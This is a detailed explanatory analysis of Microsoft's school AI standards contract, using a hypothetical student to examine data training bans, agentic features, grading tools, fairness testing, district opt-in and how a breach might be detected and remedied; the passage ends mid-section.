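The district has more influence here. Microsoft must let it turn products on or off by grade, age and use, with stricter settings for children under 13. For K-12 students, Copilot Chat stays off until an administrator enables it, according to Microsoft. Administrators can also limit students to Study and Learn, a mode that encourages them to work through problems before it gives answers. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) reported that this restriction blocks the general-purpose Copilot features. The restriction may also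 have a legal benefit, because Microsoft made Study and Learn for education, while ordinary Copilot Chat is arguably a general-purpose assistant and would therefore fall outside the Standard and its companion ban.

Study and Learn is one of many "agents", Microsoft's name for specialized assistants inside Copilot, including some that only answer questions. To limit students to Study and Learn, Microsoft instructs administrators to turn agents on for students, keep Study and Learn allowed, and then block each of the others. New agents aren't blocked automatically, so someone has to keep checking for them. Study and Learn opens first by default for K-12 customers, but that setting doesn't stop students from switching to something else.

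The contract gives Dana's teacher no particular task, and the teacher may never see what Dana types at night. If the teacher or Dana's mother does notice, either can report harm through a channel that the company must provide for students, educators and families.

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in New York's classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger". According to Keierleber, she thinks they don't adequately address the effects of AI on students' learning and well-being. That seems too harsh on the companion ban, which is specifically meant to protect students' well-being. But the ban doesn't cover a companion app that Dana downloads to her own phone.

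### When a student writes about self-harm

Suppose Dana writes to the AI tool one night that she doesn't want to wake up. Under the contract, Microsoft must have evaluated its safeguards, including its crisis protocols, for dangerous subjects that students are likely to bring up, such as suicide, abuse, violence and sex. Testers might send the product several hundred messages in a teenager's style, some direct and some indirect, and count how often it offers crisis information, misunderstands the message or makes matters worse.

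The contract doesn't prescribe that method or any other. It sets no pass mark or schedule for repeating the tests, and the clause doesn't require Microsoft to publish the results. Microsoft could meet the duty to evaluate even if a product missed one in five such messages.

Systems that detect danger may run by default, but they may not take a step with outside consequences unless a person reviews the case or the district has approved the controls. An automatic email to Dana's mother or to the police would presumably need one of these. The district therefore has to decide who receives alerts and whether anyone reads them at eleven at night, and a counselor or teacher still has to talk to Dana.

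### An assistant that can hand in homework

Suppose Dana, a student, asks an AI tool to finish her biology worksheet, submit it, and tell her teacher, Mr. Ortiz, that she is sorry it's late. Finishing the worksheet only produces text. Submitting it and messaging Mr. Ortiz are actions, and a feature that can perform them is called agentic. Typically the model produces a structured command instead of a reply, and other software carries out the command through Dana's account. Mr. Ortiz might then have no way to tell that Dana didn't submit the worksheet or send the message herself.

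Microsoft must give districts a way to switch off for students any AI feature with outside consequences. The contract lists sending messages, submitting work, changing settings, using other companies' systems and making purchases. If such a feature acts "outside of the boundary of the AI Provider's systems", it must be off for students from the start, and only an authorized district administrator can turn it on.

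That boundary could matter a great deal for homework. If Dana's school collects worksheets through another company's learning platform, submitting one crosses the boundary, so the feature must be off by default. If the school uses Assignments in Microsoft Teams, neither the worksheet nor a Teams message to Mr. Ortiz leaves Microsoft's systems. On a literal reading, Microsoft could then ship both features switched on, even though the consequences for Dana are the same in either school.

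A later sentence in the clause may close this gap. It allows "any such capability" only with the district's explicit approval, limited permissions, appropriate human oversight and complete logs. Microsoft needs approval for the Teams features too if the phrase means every agentic feature, but not if it means only the features that cross the boundary. The contract's guiding rule about doubt favors the broader reading, but a district could avoid the argument by listing in its own agreement the actions it wants turned off.

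If the district does want students to use some of these features, it would have to decide which actions to allow and, because the contract doesn't define appropriate oversight, what oversight to require. A confirmation button would at least make Dana look at the message before it is sent. It would be poor oversight of homework, since she is the one who asked for the shortcut.

None of this prevents cheating, because Dana can have the product write every answer on the worksheet, then copy the answers and hand them in herself without using an agentic feature. The contract leaves that problem to Mr. Ortiz and to settings such as Study and Learn.

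### A tool that suggests a grade or a referral

Dana's English teacher, Ms. Reyes, has 150 essays to grade. She asks an AI tool to suggest a grade for each. It suggests a C+ for Dana's essay. It also flags her spelling errors as a possible sign of dyslexia and recommends a special-education referral, a request for the school to assess whether she has a disability and needs extra services.

The main rule is that no covered AI system may make decisions for educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". Under this wording, Microsoft must leave room for a teacher to review a grade, but the teacher isn't required to do it. The software has allowed for review whether a teacher with 150 essays spends five minutes on each, which takes twelve and a half hours, or accepts each suggested grade in five seconds, which takes twelve and a half minutes.

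"Prior approval" is also unclear. It could mean that a teacher approves each grade before it counts, or that a district approves automatic grading once, in advance. The second reading would greatly weaken the rule, and it fits badly with the statement just before the rule that AI tools "do not replace human judgment".

Public summaries made the rule sound stronger than the contract's sentence, which requires only that human review be possible. The AFT announced that "AI cannot make decisions without human oversight", which is defensible if "oversight" includes an opportunity to step in. Gioino went further, reporting that companies "cannot let AI make decisions without a human reviewing them". Microsoft's fact sheet contains the line "High-risk decisions require human review", but the contract's sentence has no high-risk category.

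Some of Microsoft's existing tools have stricter limits than the contract requires. In Teams Assignments, Copilot rewrites or summarizes feedback that a teacher has already given, but doesn't evaluate student work independently or assign grades, according to Microsoft's *Summarize Assignments rubric feedback with Copilot*. Microsoft's *AI feedback for educators* explains that the teacher must write at least 50 characters before Copilot will enhance the feedback. Microsoft's *AI Feedback Suggestions* advises teachers not to base grades on AI feedback, and has them confirm each suggestion before the student sees it. Microsoft chose these limits for particular products, and the contract would not stop it from offering a covered product that suggests grades.

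### The rules that bind teachers only through training

Principle 4 also lists "prohibited uses, no exceptions". The Academy commits to instructing educators not to use AI in these ways, but the list doesn't restrict the software itself. Where the contract does limit Microsoft's software on the same subject, the limit is different and usually weaker.

| Use the Academy will teach educators to avoid | Nearest limit on Microsoft's software |
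|---|---|
| Automated grading without human review | It must allow for review or prior approval |
| Automated disciplinary decisions or recommendations based on AI analysis of behavior | It must allow for review or prior approval of decisions; the rule doesn't mention recommendations |
| Automated placement decisions, including ability grouping and special-education referrals | It must allow for review or prior approval |
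| Emotional or psychological assessment | It may not infer emotion from biometric data without the district's written approval |
| Surveillance to predict behavior | It may not track behavior or build long-term profiles without the district's written approval |

Ms. Reyes would break the first rule taught if she accepted all 150 grades unread. It is less clear whether she could act on the suggested referral, because the rule on placement mentions only decisions, while the rule on discipline also covers recommendations. She could arguably treat the suggestion as a reason to look more closely at Dana's writing. The rule on psychological assessment might still stop her from asking a chatbot whether a student has dyslexia. Teachers would need the Academy's course to explain which uses are allowed.

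She would also need to have taken the course. Even if the Academy reaches its goal of 400,000 educators, about nine in ten American teachers will not have attended. Adding the Standard to a district's agreement doesn't make the list binding on staff either, because Principle 5 rules out any new obligation on the district. If the district wants to forbid automated grading, it has to adopt and enforce a policy.

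The contract includes a form, Addendum A, that could help with this. When the Academy uses a company's product, it records the authorized and prohibited uses there. The preprinted prohibitions include automated grading without review, disciplinary decisions, companion-style interactions and unapproved autonomous actions. They omit placement and emotional assessment, which would have to be written into a blank space marked "Others". The addendum applies only to the Academy's own arrangement with the company, but a district could copy the form and add the missing prohibitions.

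There is a reasonable case for putting these rules on people, since Microsoft can't know whether Ms. Reyes read an essay before she accepted the suggested grade, or what she said about Dana in a meeting on referrals. But software can make careless use harder. The 50-character minimum already forces a teacher to write something first, and a grading tool could block a grade from being recorded until the teacher had opened the essay. The Academy could have asked for such safeguards without asking Microsoft to supervise teachers.

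### Published limits and fairness tests

Ms. Reyes should know how often the tool gets grades wrong, and for which students, before she relies on a grade it suggests. Microsoft must publish a plain-language document that explains how its covered products generate output and what data trained the models, and that lists the products' known limitations and failures. It must update the document when a product changes substantially. A separate public document, often called a model card or system card, must describe the product's capabilities and limits and ways to oversee it.

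The contract bars Microsoft from intentionally building or maintaining a system that generates content the company knows is materially false or misleading. If the product makes a mistake, Microsoft still complies as long as it has reasonable safeguards and takes corrective action when it learns of a significant problem.

Principle 8 deals with tools that work better for some students than for others. Covered products must support screen readers, keyboard navigation, captions, text-to-speech, dictation and translation for students learning English. If a district has paid for a service, every student and teacher must get all its features, so families can't buy a better tutor within the same subscription.

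Microsoft must also test its tools across diverse groups of students. To test a grading tool, it could use 200 essays by native English speakers and 200 by English learners, matched so that experienced teachers had given both sets the same grades. If the tool gave a B or better to 60% of the first set and 45% of the second, it would be grading English learners lower for work of the same quality. Microsoft's *Best practices for responsible AI use* warns teachers that AI-generated rubrics and feedback may reflect patterns that "don't serve all learners equally".

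Microsoft would probably not have to withdraw the tool in that example. It may deploy a tool that performs "materially worse" for students of color, students with disabilities or English learners only if it discloses the known limits and presents a plan to fix them. The contract gives no threshold for "materially" and no deadline for completing the plan. Microsoft's fact sheet promises that providers "disclose and fix gaps", but this clause requires only the disclosure and a plan.

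It is also unclear who will see the test results, because Principle 4 requires a company to "conduct regular fairness testing results", which seems to be missing a word such as "publish". The Academy can at least request documentation with aggregated performance data, and the company must supply it within 30 days.

### The independent study

Each company that signs the Standard must, within 12 months, fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform across different groups of students, including how accessible they are. Microsoft's deadline is presumably September 2027.

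The Academy or an independent academic institution selects the researchers, who have complete control over the questions, methods, findings and publication. Microsoft's scientists may advise the researchers, but the company may not choose, direct or remove them, or edit, delay or suppress their work. These are strong terms for company-funded research. One conflict of interest remains, because the Academy may choose the researchers while taking Microsoft's money for its courses.

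The terms are weaker on money, timing and data. The contract sets no minimum budget for the study. It sets a 12-month deadline for funding the study but no date for publishing it, so the results could arrive after the Standard's first term ends in September 2028. If Microsoft fails to pay for the study, only the Academy and the AFT can object, not a district.

The training ban bars Microsoft from using Covered Data to benchmark a model, so the company can't run its fairness tests on the essays students write in its products. The study clause doesn't permit that benchmarking either, nor does it permit Microsoft to collect or infer sensitive facts such as a student's disability. The researchers can instead use public or licensed datasets, authorized research studies, aggregate findings that protect privacy, and synthetic data made without student work.

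An authorized study in several districts, with real essays and reliable records of which students are learning English, would be the most informative of these. It would take longer and cost more than running a public set of essays through a chatbot. Because a district controls its students' essays and has the relevant records, it could run a smaller comparison itself, though privacy law would still apply.

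### New features and leaving Microsoft

Companies update AI products often, so a grading tool that a district tested in September may work differently by January. Under Principle 9, Microsoft may not activate a feature with new data practices, new agentic actions or material changes to how the AI works unless it gives notice and lets the district manage the settings.

This right to switch a feature off doesn't usually include a right to be asked first. Agentic features that act for students outside Microsoft's systems are the clearest exception. Notice may come by email, in an administrative portal or on a website. Principle 9 sets no minimum notice period, although the Academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", which may be left over from an earlier draft.

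On 17 November 2025, before the Standard, Microsoft (2025) notified administrators that Learning Zone, its app for making interactive lessons, would be on by default for education customers from 1 January. They had 45 days' notice, including Thanksgiving and the winter break, and could opt out at any time. That appears to be enough notice and control to satisfy Principle 9, but an administrator who missed the message would have found a new AI tool available to teachers after the holidays.

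A vendor can also change what an existing setting controls. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) announced that two built-in Copilot agents would stay available to license holders even where an administrator had disabled agents. These agents are general-purpose tools, so the Standard wouldn't apply to them. If Microsoft made the same change to a covered product, it would have to leave the district some way to manage the agents, but the district would still have to notice that its old setting no longer controlled them.

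If the district would rather leave, it can export its data at any time, free and in standard formats. Microsoft may not create technical, contractual or other barriers that materially hinder a move to another supplier. When the Standard ends, Microsoft must give the district at least 30 days to export its data before deleting any of it. The 90-day period in Microsoft's general terms would still apply when a subscription ends.

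These rules make the data portable, but switching takes more than moving data. Dana's old chats could move to another company's chatbot as a file, but the new chatbot might grade or tutor quite differently, and the district would have to test it and retrain its teachers. Many districts also depend on Microsoft for email, documents and student accounts. The Standard doesn't cover those general-purpose products, so even a district that replaced the chatbot easily could still find Microsoft very hard to leave.

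## How a district opts in, and what has happened since November 2026

The examples so far assumed that Dana's district had added the Standard to its agreement with Microsoft. Somebody in the district had to ask for this. The contract between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction requires the company to follow the ten principles for a school customer "who has opted in to the principles". A district that does nothing keeps its existing terms.

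The agreement took effect on 7 September 2026, and Microsoft started offering its terms to districts on 1 November. K-12 Dive mistakenly reported that the agreement would take effect on the later date. Gioino reported Brad Smith as saying that the protections would apply from 1 November whether or not a district acted, but also that they become enforceable once a district's agreement contains them. Both statements could be true if Microsoft chooses to apply the protections to all its school customers, which would probably be simpler than running one chatbot under two sets of rules. But the contract doesn't require Microsoft to do this, and a district that hasn't signed would have no claim under the Standard if Microsoft stopped.

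Parents can't opt in, although the AFT wrote in a subheading of its announcement that the agreement "hands parents and educators control". If Dana's district had never asked for the Standard, her mother could only have lobbied the district to ask.

### Asking Microsoft for the terms

A district can add the terms in the middle of a license. Microsoft promises in its fact sheet that this takes no renegotiation or renewal, and THE Journal reports that districts don't have to buy additional products. Someone with authority still has to sign, which in many districts requires a lawyer's review and perhaps a school board vote.

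Microsoft must provide a "clear, simple, and expeditious process" for requests, and the contract adds that the process should be easy to find. The fact sheet gives no form, address or office to contact, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a standard amendment. That is hard to call easy to find. A technology director would presumably start with the district's Microsoft representative, or with the reseller that handles its licenses. The work might then go like this:

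1. List the Microsoft AI tools that staff and students use. Purchase records won't show all of them, because Microsoft often adds tools at no extra charge, including a new set that Microsoft (2026) announced in June.
2. Send a dated request in writing. Microsoft must then "work diligently" to add the terms, but the contract sets no deadline for finishing.
3. Decide where the terms will go. They can go into the district's data privacy agreement, its licensing agreement or an addendum. The district's agreement should also specify which document controls if two of them conflict.
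4. Compare Microsoft's proposed wording with the Standard.
5. Sign, and then choose the settings.

The comparison in step 4 matters because a district's terms "need not be adopted in the identical form", as long as they meet or exceed the Standard's "substantive protections". Suppose Microsoft offered a two-page amendment with the sentence "Microsoft will not train generative AI models on student data." A busy administrator might mistake that for Principle 1, but the sentence would leave out smaller models, benchmarking and data from teachers, and it wouldn't mention de-identified essays. Microsoft would be wrong to offer the amendment as equivalent, but the district would have to notice the gaps. Attaching all ten principles and their definitions word for word is probably the safest course.

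The district should also add a sentence to its amendment saying that the terms last as long as its license, because the Standard could expire, or Microsoft could leave it, before the license ends. The contract expressly keeps the terms in a district's own agreement in force if the Academy or the AFT revokes Microsoft's participation, but it has no similar provision for expiry or a voluntary exit. The natural reading is that the terms last as long as the district's own agreement. However, if the amendment only referred to "the Standard", someone could argue that the terms ended when the Standard expired or Microsoft left.

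Signing changes Microsoft's obligations to the district, but the district still chooses most of the settings. It could use the checklist the Academy wrote for itself, which lists 25 tasks to complete before a product goes live. They include testing the deletion and export tools, reviewing how the product responds to a student in crisis, and giving families the required notices. A large district could assign these tasks to a team, but a district with one technology employee might have to fit them around that person's other work, such as repairing laptops.

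### Which Microsoft products count

The contract defines the products it covers by three requirements rather than listing them. The service or feature must use generative AI, it must be "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators, and people must sign in to use it under an agreement between the school and the company. If Dana opened a chatbot at home with a personal account, the Standard would not apply, even if she was doing homework.

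A second sentence excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance. They stay excluded when a school licenses them, unless they are primarily designed for education. A district that built its own tutoring chatbot on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would therefore be using an excluded product, even if only students used the chatbot.

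Marketing alone doesn't settle whether a product is covered. Microsoft's *Built for the complexity of education* (2026) lists Windows 11, the Edge browser and Teams among its products for schools, though all three are general-purpose. In another post, Microsoft described a group of offerings as "designed specifically for schools". Learning Zone and Study and Learn fit that description, but the group also included free subscriptions for college students to Microsoft 365 Premium and LinkedIn Premium Career, a job-hunting service that isn't an educational product just because students get it free.

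The definition covers "services or features", while the exclusion refers to "products", so an educational feature could be covered even if it is part of an excluded product. The exemption for Speaker Coach supports this reading. Speaker Coach works inside PowerPoint, which is ordinary office software, yet the Academy and Microsoft exempted it from part of Principle 2. They would not have needed to do so if everything in PowerPoint were already outside the contract.

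On that reading, Microsoft's main products for schools would probably divide as follows.

| Product | Likely position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Zone | Covered | It makes interactive lessons, and Microsoft presents it as a school product |
| Study and Learn | Covered | It helps students understand concepts and practice skills |
| Teach, the lesson-planning tool in Copilot | Probably covered | It is a feature for teachers, though it sits in a general app |
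| AI feedback tools in Teams Assignments | Probably covered | They are features for schoolwork inside a general product |
| Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress | Covered, with the exemption | The contract names both |
| Reading Progress | Covered when it generates passages; less clear when it analyzes a child's reading | Only the passages are clearly generative AI |
| Minecraft Education | Covered only for any generative AI features | The game is made for schools, but most of it isn't generative AI |
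| Copilot Chat | Unsettled, probably not covered | Offices and schools use the same assistant |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant | Not covered, apart from features made for education | It is mainly a workplace assistant |
| Copilot notebooks | Unsettled | Students use them to study, but businesses have them too |
| Word, Outlook, OneNote, Teams, Edge and Windows | Not covered as whole products | The contract excludes general-purpose software |

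The boundary matters even for Reading Progress, which Microsoft plainly made for schools, because its recordings can include sensitive audio of children struggling to read aloud. If the whole product is one "service" that uses generative AI, the Standard protects the recordings, but if each feature counts separately, the Standard might not cover software that only measures fluency. The first reading seems better, since the parties evidently thought that Speaker Progress, another tool that analyzes speech, needed an exemption.

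Copilot Chat is the case that affects the most students. Microsoft includes it with Microsoft 365 at no additional cost, puts it in Outlook and PowerPoint, and advertises its "enterprise data protection", all of which suggests a workplace assistant. But Microsoft's *Empowering educators with AI innovation and insights* (2025) announced its general availability for teenage students, and the company later planned to offer it inside learning platforms such as Canvas and Schoology. A district could argue that the version teenagers get is a separate service designed for education.

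That argument has some force, but "primarily" is hard to satisfy when office workers use the same assistant. The contract's rule about protecting students in cases of doubt helps the district less than usual, because the exclusion begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and names workplace assistance. Microsoft probably has the stronger case if it says that ordinary Copilot Chat is excluded.

Dana could ask Study and Learn about her essay's ending, then paste the same 900 words into ordinary Copilot Chat without noticing that different terms might apply. The Standard's full training ban would cover her essay in Study and Learn, but in Copilot Chat it might be covered only by Microsoft's general terms. A district can largely avoid this by restricting students to Study and Learn, and THE Journal reported that the restriction extends to Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. Teachers who use ordinary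 Copilot Chat for letters about their students would still have the problem.

Copilot notebooks are similarly hard to classify. A student might use one only to study for a biology test, while an office worker uses another for sales reports. Coverage under the contract depends on what the company designed and marketed the service for, so the student's purpose wouldn't make the notebook a covered product. A study feature that Microsoft built into notebooks for schools might qualify by itself.

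A district could try to settle these questions before a dispute arises by attaching a list of products to its agreement, including Copilot Chat and notebooks. The list could follow the Academy's own form, which has a line for each product's name and version. Microsoft might refuse to add Copilot Chat and notebooks, since the contract doesn't oblige it to extend the Standard to general-purpose products, but the district would at least know that before students started using them.

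The list would need regular updates. Educators Technology's *Microsoft Copilot for Education* (2026) counted 18 major updates Microsoft announced at one education trade show, BETT 2026. It noted that AI features were appearing in tools teachers already open every day, often without a new login or subscription. A list of product names should therefore include a sentence covering educational features added later.

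### Two dozen interested districts

Justin Spelhaug, the president of Microsoft Elevate, told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest by 2 December 2026 in adding the Standard to their contracts. Keierleber's article doesn't name them, and no district appears to have publicly announced signing. An interested district may only have emailed a question, or it may have an amendment awaiting a board vote.

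The two dozen districts that have signed are about 0.2% of the roughly 13,000 public school districts in the United States. If another two dozen signed every month from November 2026 until the principles expire in September 2028, the total would be about 530, or 4%.

This projection gives only a sense of scale. Many districts rely mainly on Google and may have no covered Microsoft product, so the share among eligible districts is higher than 0.2%, but the number of eligible districts isn't public. A few very large districts could also have more students than several hundred rural ones. Spelhaug gave his figure one month after the offer began, which is very little time for a public body to review and sign anything.

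Still, the opt-in design probably keeps down the number of districts that join. A district has to hear about the Standard, find the right person at Microsoft and get an amendment approved. Districts without a lawyer or a privacy officer will find this hardest, and they are also the least able to negotiate good terms by themselves.

Microsoft could have avoided the problem by putting the principles in its general product terms, which already apply to every customer. There are some reasons to ask each district instead. Districts have different agreements, some with stronger local terms, and a district may want its lawyer to see a change before it takes effect. But a supplier can promise all its customers more without their signatures, and under the contract, adoption imposes no obligations on a district. It is hard to see what a district would lose from automatic coverage.

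Under the contract, Microsoft will recommend the Standard to districts as a "best practice" and help those that want to adopt it. The company has no adoption target and doesn't have to publish a list of the districts that have signed. Without a list, parents have to ask their district whether it has signed, and outsiders have to rely on Microsoft for the total.

### The guide for families

Microsoft published a guide called "Understanding AI for Schools" on 2 December, four days before the deadline. Principle 7 required a plain-language guide within 90 days of signing. The guide must describe the main features of the covered products, what they do, whether they are on or off by default, and which controls administrators have. Microsoft also had to prepare answers to common questions about privacy, safety and responsible use.

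Microsoft had to meet with the Academy to review the drafts and consider its comments in good faith, but didn't need its approval. Microsoft must now post the materials publicly, send them to its education customers in the United States, offer webinars about them, and review them with the Academy every year. Districts get the materials whether or not they have opted in, so this is one of the few parts of the Standard that can help families in districts that haven't.

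Keierleber said the guide explains to parents how schools use Microsoft's AI tools and what educators can control. According to THE Journal, it also covers how the education products work, what protections they have and how much control administrators have. A major concern in THE Journal's account is how to give students access to AI without having it do their work. Microsoft's answer is partly the Study and Learn restriction, but this applies only where a district has turned it on. Spelhaug told Keierleber that AI tools can hinder students' progress when schools deploy them "in a casual way", without oversight from teachers.

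Dana's mother can learn from a guide like this what the district can switch off, but not what it has switched off, because everyone gets the same guide. Knowing the defaults helps only a little, since an administrator may have changed them. Copilot Chat is off by default for K-12 students, for example, but Dana's school may have enabled it last year. To find out, her mother would need a short notice from the district listing the tools Dana's grade uses, their current settings, and whether the district has adopted the Standard. The contract doesn't require such a notice, though any district could write one in an afternoon.

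The guide also has less legal weight than the principles. "They are commitments schools can hold us to," Spelhaug wrote in a blog post that THE Journal quoted. That fairly describes the data and safety terms once a district has them in its agreement. But Principle 7 describes the family materials as general information, and neither districts nor families may rely on that section or enforce it. If a feature the guide listed as off by default turned out to be on, only the Academy could complain under Principle 7. A district that depends on a particular default should put it in its own agreement.

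### The timetable to September 2028

The deadlines below count from 7 September 2026, when both sides signed.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Microsoft begins offering the terms to districts, five weeks before it had to |
| 2 December 2026 | Microsoft publishes the guide for families |
| 6 December 2026 | The 90-day deadline for the district offer, the family materials and the form that sets up the Academy's own use of Microsoft's products |
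| 28 July 2027 | Microsoft 365's current certificates for information security and privacy management expire |
| September 2027 | Microsoft must have funded the independent study of fairness and accessibility |
| 31 December 2027 | Microsoft's target for its AI-management certificate |
| September 2028 | The principles expire unless the Academy and Microsoft renew them in writing |

The AI-management certificate, ISO 42001, shows that an outside auditor has checked how an organization manages the risks of its AI systems. If Microsoft meets its target, it will hold the certificate for only about the last eight months of the two-year term. The contract requires Microsoft to be "actively pursuing" the certificate and to state a target date, so missing the date might not be a breach. A district that considers the certificate essential could ask Microsoft to make the date a firm deadline in the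 district's own agreement.

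## How a breach would be found, and who could act on it

Suppose a Microsoft engineer copies 40,000 student prompts from a covered product on 10 March 2027, removes the names and uses them to fine-tune a small model that writes practice passages for English classes. One of the prompts is Dana's essay about the summer her parents separated. Her district added the Standard to its Microsoft agreement in January. The project violates the training ban, which also covers de-identified essays, because it has nothing to do with safety.

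In an invented case, a teacher in Ohio asks the product on Monday, 4 October, for a passage about a family vacation. The passage describes a boy who hides in the car and counts streetlights until the shouting stops. The teacher shares it in an online group, where Ms. Reyes recognizes the streetlights from Dana's essay, which she graded. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has done this.

Ms. Reyes was lucky, because a model fine-tuned on 40,000 prompts would mostly pick up their style and subjects without repeating a line that anyone could recognize. Sparks noted that teachers often have no way of knowing whether a model was trained on their work or their students' data.

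### Evidence from the model

One matching detail is weak evidence, because two writers can both think of a child counting streetlights. The district could ask the product for a few hundred more passages about family trips and compare them with Dana's own copy of her essay. If several unusual details appeared in the same order, that would be hard to explain as coincidence. Whoever runs the test should use an account outside the district with memory turned off, because otherwise the product might be retrieving the stored essay, which would be a different fault from training on it.

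A district can get stronger evidence by planting a "canary" in advance, a made-up fact that appears nowhere else. For example, an employee could use a test account to submit an essay containing the sentence "Marlow Quill's locker number was 48213907." A year later, she could ask Microsoft's newer models to complete the sentence. A model that wasn't trained on it would produce the right eight digits by chance about once in 100 million tries, so a correct answer would be close to proof that the essay was used in training. But models rarely memorize a sentence that appears only once in their training data, so a wrong answer would prove very little.

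### Logs, statements and notices

Microsoft's access logs should also show who opened the prompts on 10 March and what they did, which could settle the matter. But Microsoft only has to keep that entry for 180 days, so it could have deleted the record on 6 September, four weeks before Ms. Reyes saw the passage. Microsoft's contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction also gives the Academy the right to query the logs, but doesn't mention districts.

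When a district negotiates its amendment, it could ask Microsoft to keep records longer and to give the district its own access to them. As soon as the district suspects a violation, it should send Microsoft a written demand to preserve records, because a company that destroys evidence after such a demand risks penalties in court.

The annual no-training statement is the only document in which Microsoft must say directly whether it trained on school data. A senior officer must confirm in writing that the company used no Covered Data for training in the past twelve months, except under the safety exception. Microsoft must give the statement only to the Academy, and only if the Academy asks for it. The Academy evidently plans to ask, since its yearly checklist includes receiving the statement.

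If it asked in September 2027, the officer would rely on reports from the teams under them. Those reports might not mention the engineer's project, and the officer could then sign a false statement in good faith. The requirement is still useful, because a careful officer will have somebody check before signing, and a false statement would be valuable evidence later. A district could ask the Academy for a copy or, better, require its own statement.

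The contract defines "Academy" as "the signing institution, including its students, educators, staff, and administrators". A district that copied the principles word for word into its own agreement could therefore argue that it was the "Academy" and was entitled to the statement and the logs. Replacing "Academy" with the district's name would remove the ambiguity.

Microsoft must notify a district within 72 hours of becoming aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected "Breach" of its data. The first notice can be incomplete, as long as it identifies what Microsoft is still investigating, and Microsoft must then send updates. If Dana's district emailed its suspicion at nine on Monday morning, and that email was enough to start the 72 hours, notices would be due by nine on Thursday morning. They would matter most to the other districts whose prompts the engineer copied, because those districts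 would not yet know about the copying.

The contract defines a Breach as unauthorized access to Covered Data, or its unauthorized disclosure, alteration or destruction. The definition doesn't mention unauthorized training. If the engineer opened the prompts without permission, that was unauthorized access. But if a manager had approved the project, Microsoft could argue that the access was authorized, even if the company then misused the data. The district's best reply is probably that the product showed part of Dana's essay to a stranger in Ohio, which is an unauthorized disclosure. That argument works only because the model repeated her words. A district can close the gap by adding prohibited training to the definition of a Breach.

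The 72-hour deadline applies only to reporting a breach, though Sparks summarized the rule as requiring Microsoft to report breaches within 72 hours and fix them. In penetration tests, outside experts try to break into a system, and Microsoft has 30 days to fix the critical and high-severity weaknesses they find and 90 days to fix medium ones. Gioino's report that Microsoft must fix security issues within a set deadline is true of these weaknesses, but the contract sets no such deadline for ending a violation of the training ban.

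### What the certificates cover

Principle 5 requires Microsoft to hold, or be working toward, several independent certificates. An addendum records the company's certification status in September 2026.

| Certificate | What it covers | Microsoft's entry |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether security controls worked over a period of time | Microsoft 365: renewed 30 September 2025, with a bridge letter through August 2026 |
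| ISO 27001 | Management of information security | Microsoft 365: expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 27701 | Management of personal data | Microsoft 365: expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 42001 | Management of AI systems, including the data used to build them | Not yet held; target 31 December 2027 |
| CSA STAR | Entry in a public registry of cloud security practices | Microsoft 365: created or renewed 14 October 2025 |
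| FedRAMP Moderate | Security of cloud services for US federal agencies | "Not available for Microsoft Education Products" |

A bridge letter is a company's own assurance that its controls haven't changed materially since the last audit. Microsoft's letter covered the period only to the end of August, a week before the signing. The next annual audit was presumably due within weeks, and a district should ask to see the result. It should also ask whether the certificates cover the products it uses, since the entries list Microsoft 365 but not, for instance, Learning Zone.

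Most school districts don't need the missing FedRAMP authorization, and the contract requires it only when a particular customer or use does. Schools that the federal government runs, such as those for military families, might need it.

The audits behind these certificates would probably not have exposed the engineer, because auditors usually test only a sample. If Microsoft handled 5,000 requests for access to data in a year and an auditor examined 25, the chance that the engineer's request was among them would be 0.5%. Even if it was, the auditor would mainly check whether the right person had approved it. ISO 42001 is the most relevant standard because it covers where the data for AI systems comes from, but Microsoft isn't certified to it yet.

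Penetration tests are also poorly suited to finding this kind of breach, because they check whether an outsider could get in, and the engineer already had access. The contract is inconsistent about how the Academy gets the results. Principle 6 makes them available on request, but an addendum requires Microsoft to send a summary within 30 days of every test.

Microsoft's public trust page must list the company's certificates, recent audit summaries and known security incidents affecting education customers. Microsoft has to update it at least quarterly, so an incident discovered in early October might not appear until January. A manager-approved training project might never appear if Microsoft didn't regard it as a security incident.

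Gioino's article quotes Brad Smith as saying that the best medicine for anybody is "sunshine transparency", and mentions annual certification requirements and audit rights. But most of the evidence goes to the Academy, some of it under confidentiality terms. The audit rights are also limited. The Academy can obtain reports from Microsoft's auditors and query the access logs, and Microsoft must keep records of its use of the safety exception available for audit, but nothing in the contract lets the Academy or a district send its own expert to inspect a training dataset.

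### What Dana's district could do

Because the district has the Standard in its agreement, it can terminate over a material breach that Microsoft fails to cure. It can also seek damages and any other remedy that its agreement or the law provides. In the AFT press release, Michael Mulgrew said the Standard "empowers school districts to end agreements and seek damages". This is correct, though he didn't mention that Microsoft gets a chance to fix the breach before a district can terminate on this ground.

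The district would first have to show that Microsoft used Covered Data. If Microsoft replied that the project was a safety measure, it would have to prove that it met every condition of the safety exception. In a lawsuit, the district could demand the training records through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery is probably the best way to learn what happened, but the district needs a credible case to reach that stage.

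The district might recover little in damages. Damages generally compensate for losses the district can prove, such as legal fees its agreement lets it recover, letters to families and a replacement product. Dana's embarrassment wouldn't count because it isn't the district's loss. If the tool came with the license at no extra charge, there might be no fee to refund. Software agreements also commonly cap damages, and the Standard doesn't remove such a cap.

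A district with enough bargaining power could ask for a fixed payment instead, say $25 for each student whose data Microsoft used for training. If Microsoft used the data of all 20,000 students in a district, it would owe $500,000. A court would enforce the sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a penalty.

The quickest remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. The district, the Academy or the AFT can seek one without waiting for the contract's cure period to end, where it is reasonably necessary to prevent or limit certain harms, including "prohibited AI training". On 5 October the district could ask a judge to order Microsoft to take the model offline. The judge would want evidence, and might refuse if the only evidence was one line about streetlights. The case would be much stronger if the model had completed the canary's locker number.

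### What the Academy and the AFT could do

The Academy can act even if Dana's district would rather not, because Microsoft promised the Academy that it would follow the principles for every district that opted in. The contract sets out a procedure:

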